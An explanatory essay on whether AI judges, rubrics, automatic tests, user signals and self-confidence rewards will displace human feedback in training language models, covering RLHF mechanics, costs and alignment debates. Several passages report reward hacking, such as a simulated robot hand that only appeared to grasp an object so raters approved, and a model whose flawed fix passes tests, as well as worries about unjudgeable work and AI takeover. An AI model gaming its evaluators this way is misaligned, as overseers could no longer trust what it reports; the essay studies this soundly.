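# Will cheaper or lower-quality reward signals displace human feedback in training AI systems?

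## Where the reward comes from when a language model is trained

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For the first widely used chatbots, the signal came from people who compared answers and picked the better one, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A score can also come from another AI model, from a program that checks the answer, or from users' clicks. Most of these cost far less than human ratings. Since about 2015, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) have worried that such signals would displace careful human judgement. Whether they will depends on what each signal measures and on what counts as displacement.

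### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word or piece of a word comes next. The resulting model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the stages after pretraining, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

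Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect requests with good answers attached and train the model to reproduce those answers, which teaches it to reply instead of rambling. This approach is limited because somebody has to write the answers, and there is no single correct answer when it comes to tone, tact or creativity. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

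In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, or policy, writes its own answers, and the algorithm uses a reward to determine which to encourage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward sources, gives the arithmetic of one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The developer draws several answers to one request and scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first two answers therefore get +1 and the last two get −1, and training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the request. The arithmetic doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so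 a developer can swap one source for another without rebuilding the rest.

### RLHF step by step

The standard version of RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small differences in data collection.

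After fine-tuning the model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to compare several of the model's answers to the same request. In the simplest form of this task, a person sees two answers and picks one. To save time, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Other developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, though Lambert explains that developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, and both answers can be wrong.

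The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number: how good an answer is. The link between that number and a person's choice is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

chance that A is chosen over B = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater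 picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book. A reward model can rank two bad answers correctly without indicating how bad they are.

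Last comes the training of the policy. It writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever scores well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this stage)

The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and β sets how steeply. It is needed because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to the raters' comparisons, and it is most reliable on answers like those they saw. A policy that drifts far enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

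How often raters agree with one another roughly limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so they did about as well as another rater would have. Even with this limited accuracy, training produced an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers contractors preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

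The human comparisons covered about 33,000 requests, and the final stage ran on another 31,000 with no human labels. So even in the classic form of RLHF, the rewards come from a model trained one step earlier to imitate human judgments.

### Other places a reward can come from

The smallest change to this procedure is to replace the human rater with a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. The feedback model receives a request, two answers and a principle written by people, and picks the answer that fits the principle better, so people no longer read the answers. Its picks train a reward model exactly as human picks would.

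A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. For each request, a person or, more often, a model writes a list of weighted criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or not. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward for medical questions by adding the weights of the criteria met and dividing by the sum of all the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer loses points for each fault it contains, and a perfect answer earns 1.

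A program can score some answers without a judge, by running code against a suite of tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Developers call this score a verifiable reward, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program can also check whether an answer follows an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g". According to *RubricHub* (2026), a paper on a dataset of rubrics, the main constraint is that the task must have a clear right answer, which much of what people ask for does not.

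Developers can derive a reward from how users respond to a model's output. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of a reinforcement-learning system's documentation, describes a code-editor plugin that records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, uses rewards from user behavior on a commercial scale. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. Among other measures, it tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. They describe the objective as noisy and requiring large batches.

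The cheapest reward comes from the model itself. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the more uneven those probabilities are, the more certain the model is. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) averages a measure of this certainty over an answer and uses it in GRPO in place of an outside score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that such rewards work by sharpening preferences the model already has, which helps as long as its confidence goes with being correct, and that training collapses when pushed past what the model knows.

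### One request under each signal

An invented example shows how much the choice of reward matters. A programmer at an online shop asks a model to fix a bug and explain the fix. The function that averages a product's ratings crashes when the product has no reviews. The model changes the function to return 0, which stops the crash. Its explanation is short and fluent, but it wrongly attributes the crash to a rounding error instead of division by zero. The change also makes every product without reviews appear in the shop with zero stars.

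| Source of reward | What would raise or lower the reward | What could easily leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human rater | The wrong explanation; the zero stars, if the rater thinks about the shop | Faults in parts of the program the rater has not opened |
| AI judge | The wrong explanation, probably; also length and style | Whether the code runs, unless the judge can run it |
| Rubric | Whatever the criteria mention | The zero stars, if no criterion mentions them |
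| Program check | The crash, which is gone | The entire explanation; the zero stars, if no test covers them |
| User behaviour | Whether the programmer keeps the edit | A fault that customers report a week later |
| The model's confidence | How certain the model was of its words | Whether the words are true |

The same answer therefore earns different marks depending on how it is judged. It scores 1 out of 1 on a test for the crash, and 7 out of 10 on a rubric that gives 5 points for ending the crash, 3 for naming the true cause and 2 for brevity. A programmer who accepts the edit without reading the explanation gives it full marks, while a careful rater might well prefer an answer that asked what the shop wanted to display.

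A developer can combine rows of the table. For example, a test can score the code in a response while a judge or a reward model scores the explanation. In the last stage of training its R1 model, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences, according to Lambert.

### Why cheap and low-quality are different complaints

Cheap reward signals can be accurate, though worries about displacement often assume they are poor. A unit test costs almost nothing to run and is exact about what it tests, whereas a contractor in a hurry costs more and gives noisy answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some raters now pass the work to a chatbot. Those developers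 are then paying human rates for AI labels.

"Low-quality" also covers both noise and bias, which affect training differently. Noise is random error, which averages out with more data. If each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five raters picks it 84% of the time. Bias is error in a constant direction. A judge that favours the longer answer will favour it all five times, so asking again doesn't help. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. This probably understates human bias. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated, for instance when a whole pool of raters comes to prefer evasive answers, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes they share.

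Reward signals also differ in coverage, which is how much the judge can observe. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it only appeared to grasp the object. More raters, or better-paid ones, would have had the same view. The unit test in the shop example has no noise or bias, and its only weakness is coverage.

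Plesner and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich and the data vendor Handshake AI, measured how well cheaper AI judges train models compared with more expensive ones. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial requests, using a series of AI judges to provide the reward. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 on the study's most thorough settings cost $133.20. Grading them with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, on lighter settings cost 45 cents, and the models trained with Gemma finished on average within about one point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge in the comparison. Some judges were too poor, however. The smallest Qwen3 model ended up well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the reference judges. The study used no human raters in its training runs, and Opus was too expensive to serve as a training judge,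 so the results compare cheap AI judges with less cheap ones and don't show how either compares with people.

### Four ways to measure displacement

Human feedback here means people's judgements of a model's own outputs. A person who writes a test or a rubric contributes to training but doesn't judge an output, and a user who presses Tab to accept a suggestion is trying to get work done. Yang and colleagues make much the same distinction. They ask whether human judgement is still the main way to evaluate each new output, and grant that people may continue to supply the goals, rules and reference answers. Displacement then means that another signal takes over the judging role, which can be measured in at least four ways.

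The share of labels is the proportion of recorded judgements that came from people. It is easy to count, but it is often misread because a program can produce millions of judgements overnight, each of very little value to training.

One measure of human feedback's role is the share of reinforcement-learning compute used to optimize a reward derived from people. This measure tracks where the effort in that stage goes, but the stage itself may be small. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, though he expects the later stages of training to keep growing.

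The share of spending is the proportion of money spent on reward signals that goes to human judgement. It can stay high simply because people are expensive.

The worry about displacement is about the share of influence, which is how much of the finished model's behaviour depends on human judgments. A developer could estimate this share by retraining the model without the human data and counting the requests for which the answer changes in a way users care about.

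Human feedback can make up a smaller share of the reward signals while taking a larger share of the spending. For example, a hypothetical company buys 100,000 comparisons from general contractors at $5 each in one year and spends $500,000 on automatic checks. The next year it buys 50,000 comparisons from doctors and engineers at $40 each, and greatly expands its automatic checks for the same $500,000. Human comparisons rise from 50% to 80% of its spending on the two.

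| Human feedback as a share of | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100,000 of 200,000 (50%) | 50,000 of 10 million (0.5%) |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 8,000 of 10,000 processor-hours (80%) | 20,000 of 200,000 processor-hours (10%) |
| Spending on reward signals | $0.5 million of $1 million (50%) | $2 million of $2.5 million (80%) |
| Influence (answers that change without it) | 30% | 40% |

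Human feedback has nearly collapsed on the first two rows but gained ground on the last two, because the company now saves its experts for questions that no program can check, which are also the ones its users notice. In the compute row, the hours used for human-derived rewards more than doubled even though their share fell. A different company could instead spend heavily on raters whose labels hardly change the final model. Outsiders can sometimes estimate labels, compute and spending from technical reports and contracts, but measuring influence requires a second training run. Even the simpler question of how the latest models' preference data divides between people and AI judges is unknown, according to Lambert.

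## The case that cheaper signals will win

Human feedback goes out of date faster than most labelled data. A developer can pay people once to label a million photographs and then train any number of image classifiers on the labels, because the photographs stay the same. A rating of a chatbot's answer applies only to that answer, and the next chatbot will write different ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, described this problem in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. He warned that the expense of collecting feedback could hinder the training methods he thought best for alignment.

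### Why feedback on outputs can't be stored

Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. Its developer could avoid the problem by storing questions with answers that people wrote, and training the system to reproduce those answers. Christiano thought this a poor substitute. An answer that differs from the stored one gets no reward, even if it is equally good. The system also has to answer the way a person would, so it can't learn to give better answers than people do on subjects that are easy for it, or to say it doesn't know something that every person knows. And in a real conversation, users respond to the system's mistakes, which soon leads to questions unlike any of the stored ones.

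Rating the answers that a system actually gives solves these problems, but each new system needs new ratings, and even a single system needs more as it learns, because its answers change. In the earlier online shop example, suppose raters spend a month marking down fixes that leave the ratings function crashing. Their work is useful as long as models keep making that mistake. Once a model learns to stop the crash by showing zero stars, someone has to notice and mark that down too. The old labels keep some value, since a reward model fitted to them can score new answers, though less reliably.

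Christiano believed that training with more human interaction tends to be better for alignment, and several methods that interested him needed a lot of it. If interaction is expensive, methods that do without it gain an advantage regardless of how well they capture what people want. He thought the expense was already slowing research. One of his examples was training a model to explain its own decisions. He thought this would need human feedback because there are so many possible explanations and the right kind may depend on the model.

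He was setting out a research programme, though, and he offered three remedies. The first was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and let it do most of the scoring, which is what a reward model does. (He left open whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them, but noted that comparisons would spare developers from having to keep adjusting scores as the system improved.) The second was to ask people only about the cases where their answers would be most informative. The third was to combine a little feedback with the large amounts of other data developers already have.

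By 2016 Christiano and other researchers were working on a version of the third remedy called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only some of its attempts, perhaps a random 10%, and has to learn almost as fast as if it saw the reward every time. An agent that ignores the rest of its attempts will learn slowly, so it has to find easily checked clues that predict the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot's true reward might be a person's detailed inspection. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and that checking for visible dirt predicts it a little less well but takes almost no effort. It can then practise mainly on visible dirt, while occasional inspections penalise it for hiding the mess under the rug.

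Suppose a human judgement costs ten times as much as producing the answer. Compared with judging no answers, judging every answer multiplies the cost of training by eleven, judging one in ten doubles it, and judging one in a hundred adds 10%. In the last case people supply only 1% of the rewards, but their feedback still determines what the robot treats as a clean room, so its influence could remain large. Cheaper signals could therefore supply most of the rewards without displacing human judgement in the sense that alignment researchers care about, provided the occasional inspections catch the clues that fail.

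### From cost to competition

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* (also on Arbital), Christiano explained why he doubted that people could keep using an expensive method without being pushed to cut costs. He called a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with the technology of the time. As AI gets cheaper relative to human labour, involving people becomes a greater disadvantage, and in the long run an efficient system can use hardly any human labour. Suppose a person's comparison costs $5 and the computing behind the answers costs $1. Leaving out the person makes the process six times cheaper. If the cost of computing later falls to one cent, leaving out the person makes it about 500 times cheaper, even though the price of human judgement hasn't changed.

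Christiano thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold gap. His reasoning rested on compound growth. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its holder's relative influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. The upper figure is roughly the effect of an investor earning 100% a year instead of 10%, since money that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. The estimate assumes that the advantage lasts and that its owners reinvest everything, which are strong assumptions for a saving on training data. But it explains why he cared much more about the size of the gap than about whether one existed.

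In a later essay, *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano turned this into a requirement that alignment methods be "competitive". He argued that a developer can't adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but he expected it to be hard within one country and harder between countries, since a cautious country could fall behind a reckless one. He asked for methods whose extra cost, as a fraction of the total, shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful. Spending on human judgement would fit this pattern if it rose from $1 million for a $10 million model to $10 million for a $1 billion model, because the fraction would fall from 10% to 1%.

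Applied to reward signals, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reward based on human judgement costs more than one from a weaker signal. The evidence on price is in "What human feedback costs beside the alternatives". The total bill also depends on how many judgements a developer needs, which is the subject of "Whether larger models need less human feedback".
2. Training on the weaker signal gives a product that is nearly as good. The tests of this are in "Whether AI judges and weaker supervisors train as good a model", "How far rewards checked by programs and rubrics reach" and "What happens when a weak signal is optimised hard".
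3. Developers compete so closely that none of them can keep paying for a difference that its customers hardly notice. "What commercial adoption shows" compares this with what companies do.
4. Developers who pay for human judgement therefore switch to weaker signals or lose ground to those who have switched. The same section on adoption tests this conclusion, and "The case that human judgement will keep its place" sets out the main replies to the whole argument.

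The second premise is easier to satisfy than it looks, because buyers only have to think the product is nearly as good. A coding assistant trained on tests alone would stop the crash in the online shop, and so would one trained by careful raters. A customer who tries both for an afternoon sees two working fixes. Nobody notices the zero stars until a week later, when the customer may blame the shop's own programmers. Competition rewards quality that buyers can observe, so the argument is most worrying when faults are hard to see, which is also when careful judgement is most expensive.

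The first premise supports the argument less than its position suggests. Human judgements could cost a thousand times as much as automatic checks and still be a small part of the cost of a model. If human feedback makes up 2% of a developer's total costs, a rival who drops it saves 2%, well within the gap that Christiano thought society could handle. Expense alone would drive out human feedback only if it were a large share of the developer's total costs. Delay could also matter a good deal if AI systems come to improve themselves, since a cautious developer would wait for a person to understand each change while a rival approved it at once.

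Competition can also be weaker than the third premise requires. Christiano allowed that a safety-conscious project with a large lead could use inefficient methods for as long as it kept the lead. He also expected that researchers and engineers would generally prefer to work on projects they thought were good for humanity. He thought this preference could make up for a small gap in efficiency but was unsure about a large one.

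### What safety researchers expected to happen by default

Many people thought human feedback was too expensive before anyone had tried it at scale. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. RLHF proved them wrong, at least for InstructGPT and the chatbots that followed. The prediction that human feedback will become unaffordable has therefore failed once already, though models were much smaller then and were trained with much less reinforcement learning.

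In a 2022 comment, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that people in her field had worked on human feedback partly to move the culture of AI laboratories away from "automated and easy rewards", such as those for predicting the next word, winning games and proving theorems. A laboratory could train on these and wait for the model to become clever enough to follow instructions as well, which Cotra considered an even worse plan than using human feedback. Her other two reasons were that ordinary human feedback has to work before techniques in which AI systems help people to judge, such as having two models debate in front of a human, and that researchers need it as a realistic baseline for testing whether more elaborate schemes do any better.

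Cotra's comment describes these researchers' motives. It doesn't measure what laboratories would have done without the push, but it does show that the researchers saw automatic rewards as the easiest option. Cotra also thought that many of them agreed that training powerful systems on human feedback alone would probably end with AI taking control from people, and she advised against spending much more effort on refining human feedback.

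Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reached the related conclusion that a competitive alignment method must get its capabilities from nearly free data. He started from the scaling hypothesis, the view that strong capabilities come from training large models on a great deal of data. If abundant data is effectively free, a developer who uses it will outdo one who doesn't. Pretraining was the only way Shah knew to get capabilities from such data. He allowed that the policy itself could skip pretraining if a pretrained reward model supplied it with unlimited free rewards, but then the reward model would have learned from the free data instead.

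Shah's claim is narrower than the argument from competition. It is about where capabilities come from, so a developer can accept it and still pay people to steer how the model uses them. InstructGPT was trained this way, with a small amount of human judgement added to an enormous amount of free text. The claim becomes a stronger argument against human feedback if reinforcement learning grows from a small part of training into a main source of capabilities. The rewards would then have to be nearly free, for the same reason the text had to be.

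He also suggested that the data has far more influence than the training objective on the resulting model. He estimated that choosing a pretraining objective determines perhaps tens of bits of information, while choosing a dataset determines millions. He called this the weakest step in his reasoning, since an objective can matter even if most of the influence lies elsewhere. If he is right, counting rewards will exaggerate how much any reward signal, including human feedback, shapes a finished model.

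### A ceiling on discovery

Some researchers think human feedback would lose its place even if it cost nothing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, object to human prejudgement. This is their term for an expert's verdict on an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent that learns from such verdicts can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits its performance.

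An example using GRPO, described earlier, shows how this works. A model gives four answers to an engineering problem. Three follow the textbook, and the fourth uses an unfamiliar design that would perform better. The rater gives the textbook answers 1 each and the unfamiliar one 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so after normalization the textbook answers get about +0.58 each and the unfamiliar one gets about −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model away from its best design three times as hard as towards any of the others. If the ratings had come from building and measuring all four designs, the signs would have been reversed.

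Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from such measurements, and they call these rewards grounded. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from the measured strength of its materials. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who approves of the cake after only reading the recipe is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton object more to judgements made before the result is known than to human feedback itself, and most of the RLHF described so far relies on such judgements.

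Silver and Sutton's main evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, began with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier program, AlphaZero, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. These cases show that learning from outcomes can take a system past its human examples. But board games and formal proofs have rules that define success, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these earlier agents did not progress to open-ended problems with vague rewards. They expect agents to do so once they can act on their own in the real world over long periods, with rewards tied to whichever measurements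 suit the goal. They see agents that operate computers and stronger reinforcement-learning methods as signs that this is close.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces this argument to Sutton's "bitter lesson", a short 2019 essay. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own intuitions into AI systems, and that methods using a lot of computing and little built-in knowledge keep outperforming those systems. Physics World reported that Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without any human data, including pretraining data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits the company with proving that agents can develop non-human ways of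 reasoning, but Sequoia is an investor in it, so the claim needs independent support.

The history of AI hasn't moved only in the direction Sutton describes. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Aarti Singh, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares it to a pendulum. She describes a fifty-year swing from the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied heavily on people, to models of the 2020s that learned from raw data with little or no human feedback. She then points to the growing effort to align those models with human values, which brings people back in.

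Grounded rewards aren't always cheap, which separates Silver and Sutton's case from Christiano's. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however good the AI that designed it. A chemist could give an opinion of the molecule in an hour, and a developer who cared only about price might well choose the chemist. The reason to choose the trial is that it reveals something the chemist doesn't know.

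Silver and Sutton also keep a place for human feedback. They admit that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement would be hard to steer towards what its user wanted, so they propose a lower level, where the agent learns from measurements, and an upper level, where the user's reactions adjust which measurements count. If a user asks to get fitter, the agent's reward might at first be based on steps, sleep and heart rate. If the user then complains of exhaustion, the system gives steps less weight and sleep more. A small amount of human data could thus guide a large amount of automatic learning, which is close to what Christiano hoped to get from semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

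### Work that people can't judge

A ceiling may keep a developer from discoveries that the model could have made. Alignment researchers worry more about raters who approve of work that is wrong. Jacob Hilton notes in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* that people commonly worry about errors that arise because evaluation is too difficult for humans. If those errors make a bad policy look better than a good one, training will favour the bad one.

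Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, frames the difficulty as how to supervise AI on hard tasks, rather than the more common question of how to supervise an AI that is smarter than people. He reasons that people will want smarter systems mainly for hard tasks anyway (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). Framed this way, the problem can arise before AI is superhuman, whenever a model does work that the available raters can't check, such as writing a program too long to review in the one afternoon a rater has.

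Christiano has used the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could have done for them. Approving it and waiting for results amounts to using a grounded reward, so being unable to judge the argument pushes developers toward what Silver and Sutton recommend. If developers refuse, they can keep relying on human judgement, but a competitor who is willing to approve will pull ahead.

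Another response is to help the human judge. In their 2018 research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued that developers would have to improve users' ability to evaluate in complex domains. This would preserve human feedback, but each judgement would cost more because it would require assistance as well as a person. Christiano similarly points out that many proposed remedies for the known weaknesses of RLHF still involve learning from expensive evaluations. The limits of human judgement are therefore a good reason to expect developers to rely less on unaided raters. Whether a cheaper signal takes over depends on whether assisted judgement works and whether developers will pay for it, which leads back to the argument from competition.

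Hilton adds that even a perfect method for judging difficult work could fail simply because people carried it out badly. How to prevent that depends on how much data is needed. A company could have several experts check each judgement if it needed a few thousand, but not if it needed a hundred million.

### Why some welcome the change and others fear it

Silver and Sutton welcome the shift because they expect new science from it, and they also see benefits for safety. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step. They suggest that if an AI set out to turn everything into paperclips, as in the well-known thought experiment, people could modify its reward in response to signs of human concern long before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments also take time, which might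 slow AI's self-improvement. They grant that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much less hopeful in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and the discussion beneath it. He points out that today's language models get most of their behavioural tendencies from pretraining on human text, and that reinforcement learning only favours some of those tendencies over others. The agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind would get nearly all of theirs from reinforcement learning. Byrnes fears that such an agent would be "sociopathic", either because it was thinking about its reward or because ruthlessness had come to seem the right way to behave. Losing human raters would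 then matter less than losing human text, which currently gives a model many ordinary habits before reinforcement learning begins.

One participant in that discussion leaned towards the more optimistic view that developers may have to solve reward hacking (high scores earned in ways nobody intended) before they can build extremely capable systems, in which case commercial pressure would help solve part of the alignment problem. Another expected developers to patch the failures they found, so that systems would behave well in the cases that had been tested but eventually fail in one that hadn't.

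The two camps differ most over whether people will notice a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton rely on human concern, which is itself a human judgement, to correct the agent. This works much less well for the accelerator design than for paperclips, because anyone can see a growing pile of paperclips, while the people who are supposed to object to the design can't tell whether anything is wrong with it.

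## The case that human judgement will keep its place

People who expect human judgement to survive answer the argument from competition in two ways. Some say that human feedback costs more than the alternatives, but not by enough to stop developers from paying people to judge what their models produce. Others say that human judgement moves upstream, with people writing the principles, rubrics, tests and evaluations that machines apply. On this view, people keep their say even if machines give out nearly all the rewards.

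### The experiment that tested the price

In 2017 the main objection to human feedback was its cost. A reinforcement-learning agent might need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could afford to pay a person to watch and score all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues aimed to cut the amount of human feedback needed by several orders of magnitude.

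The method was an early form of RLHF that used short video clips instead of written answers. While the agent practised a task, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model and the agent both kept learning as the comparisons came in. The researchers trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters can make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

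The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match one that could see the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more mixed results. The agent did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did and needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

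Those tasks already had a reward that a program could compute. In a more interesting test, which had no such reward, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do consecutive backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

In the preprint of the paper, Christiano and colleagues also calculated that a single Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour, for five hours of comparisons at the US minimum wage. They concluded that efforts to reduce the number of judgements were already hitting diminishing returns. They estimated that the reward model had cut the human work roughly a thousandfold, so the same run without it would have needed about $36,000 of labour, and only about $36 of that was left to save.

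Human feedback was a large share of the total, though, at $36 out of $61. With a free reward, the same agent could have been trained for 41% of the cost. Atari provides such a reward through the game's score, but the backflip had none, and the researchers couldn't see how to write one. Human feedback was worth buying for the backflip because nothing else would have worked, and an AI judge that could watch the clips would have changed the comparison.

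The price also depended on how easy the judgements were. Judging a backflip takes a few seconds, but a programmer might need an hour to review a model's code, which is as long as those contractors spent on about 900 judgements.

### What affordability was meant to prove

Christiano explained in 2023 why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people, perhaps with help from AI, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and the model is trained to act in ways that rate well. He expected simple versions of this to run into serious trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted more research on these problems, but most researchers he talked to weren't interested because they believed expensive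 evaluation was impractical "for more boring reasons."

If simple comparisons had been too expensive to collect, debate between models and the other ambitious methods that build on such comparisons would have been too expensive as well. Christiano also thought that much of the older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed a prohibitive amount of data, so testing whether it did would help researchers decide what to work on. He considered a demonstration with a program in place of the human rater, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

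His claim was therefore a modest one. The experiment showed that developers could afford to train on human judgements, which says nothing about whether the judgements are right, and Christiano himself warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. (He also doubted that RLHF mattered much to companies' revenue, which others disputed after ChatGPT; "What commercial adoption shows" covers that argument.)

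Language models have raised the sums involved. In the comments under Jacob Hilton's essay on alignment data, one participant hoped that a few hundred hours of human feedback would be enough, which would keep the alignment tax low. The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to train a model more safely. Hilton replied that recent RLHF projects had already used thousands of hours. He thought it pretty likely that developers would be able to pay a tax of more than 1% of total training costs, "essentially because people don't want to die". That would cover well over a hundred times as much data as those projects used, if it turned out to be necessary. (How much is necessary is the subject of "Whether larger models need less human feedback".)

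If a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train, a 1% tax is $10 million, which pays for 200,000 hours of human judgement at $50 an hour. That is enough for 180 million comparisons at four seconds each, or 200,000 careful reviews at an hour each. A thousand raters could do the work in five 40-hour weeks. The cost looks manageable, and 1% is well below the 10% gap that Christiano thought society could probably handle. The five-week delay might be a bigger problem than the cost if a competitor's AI judge finished overnight.

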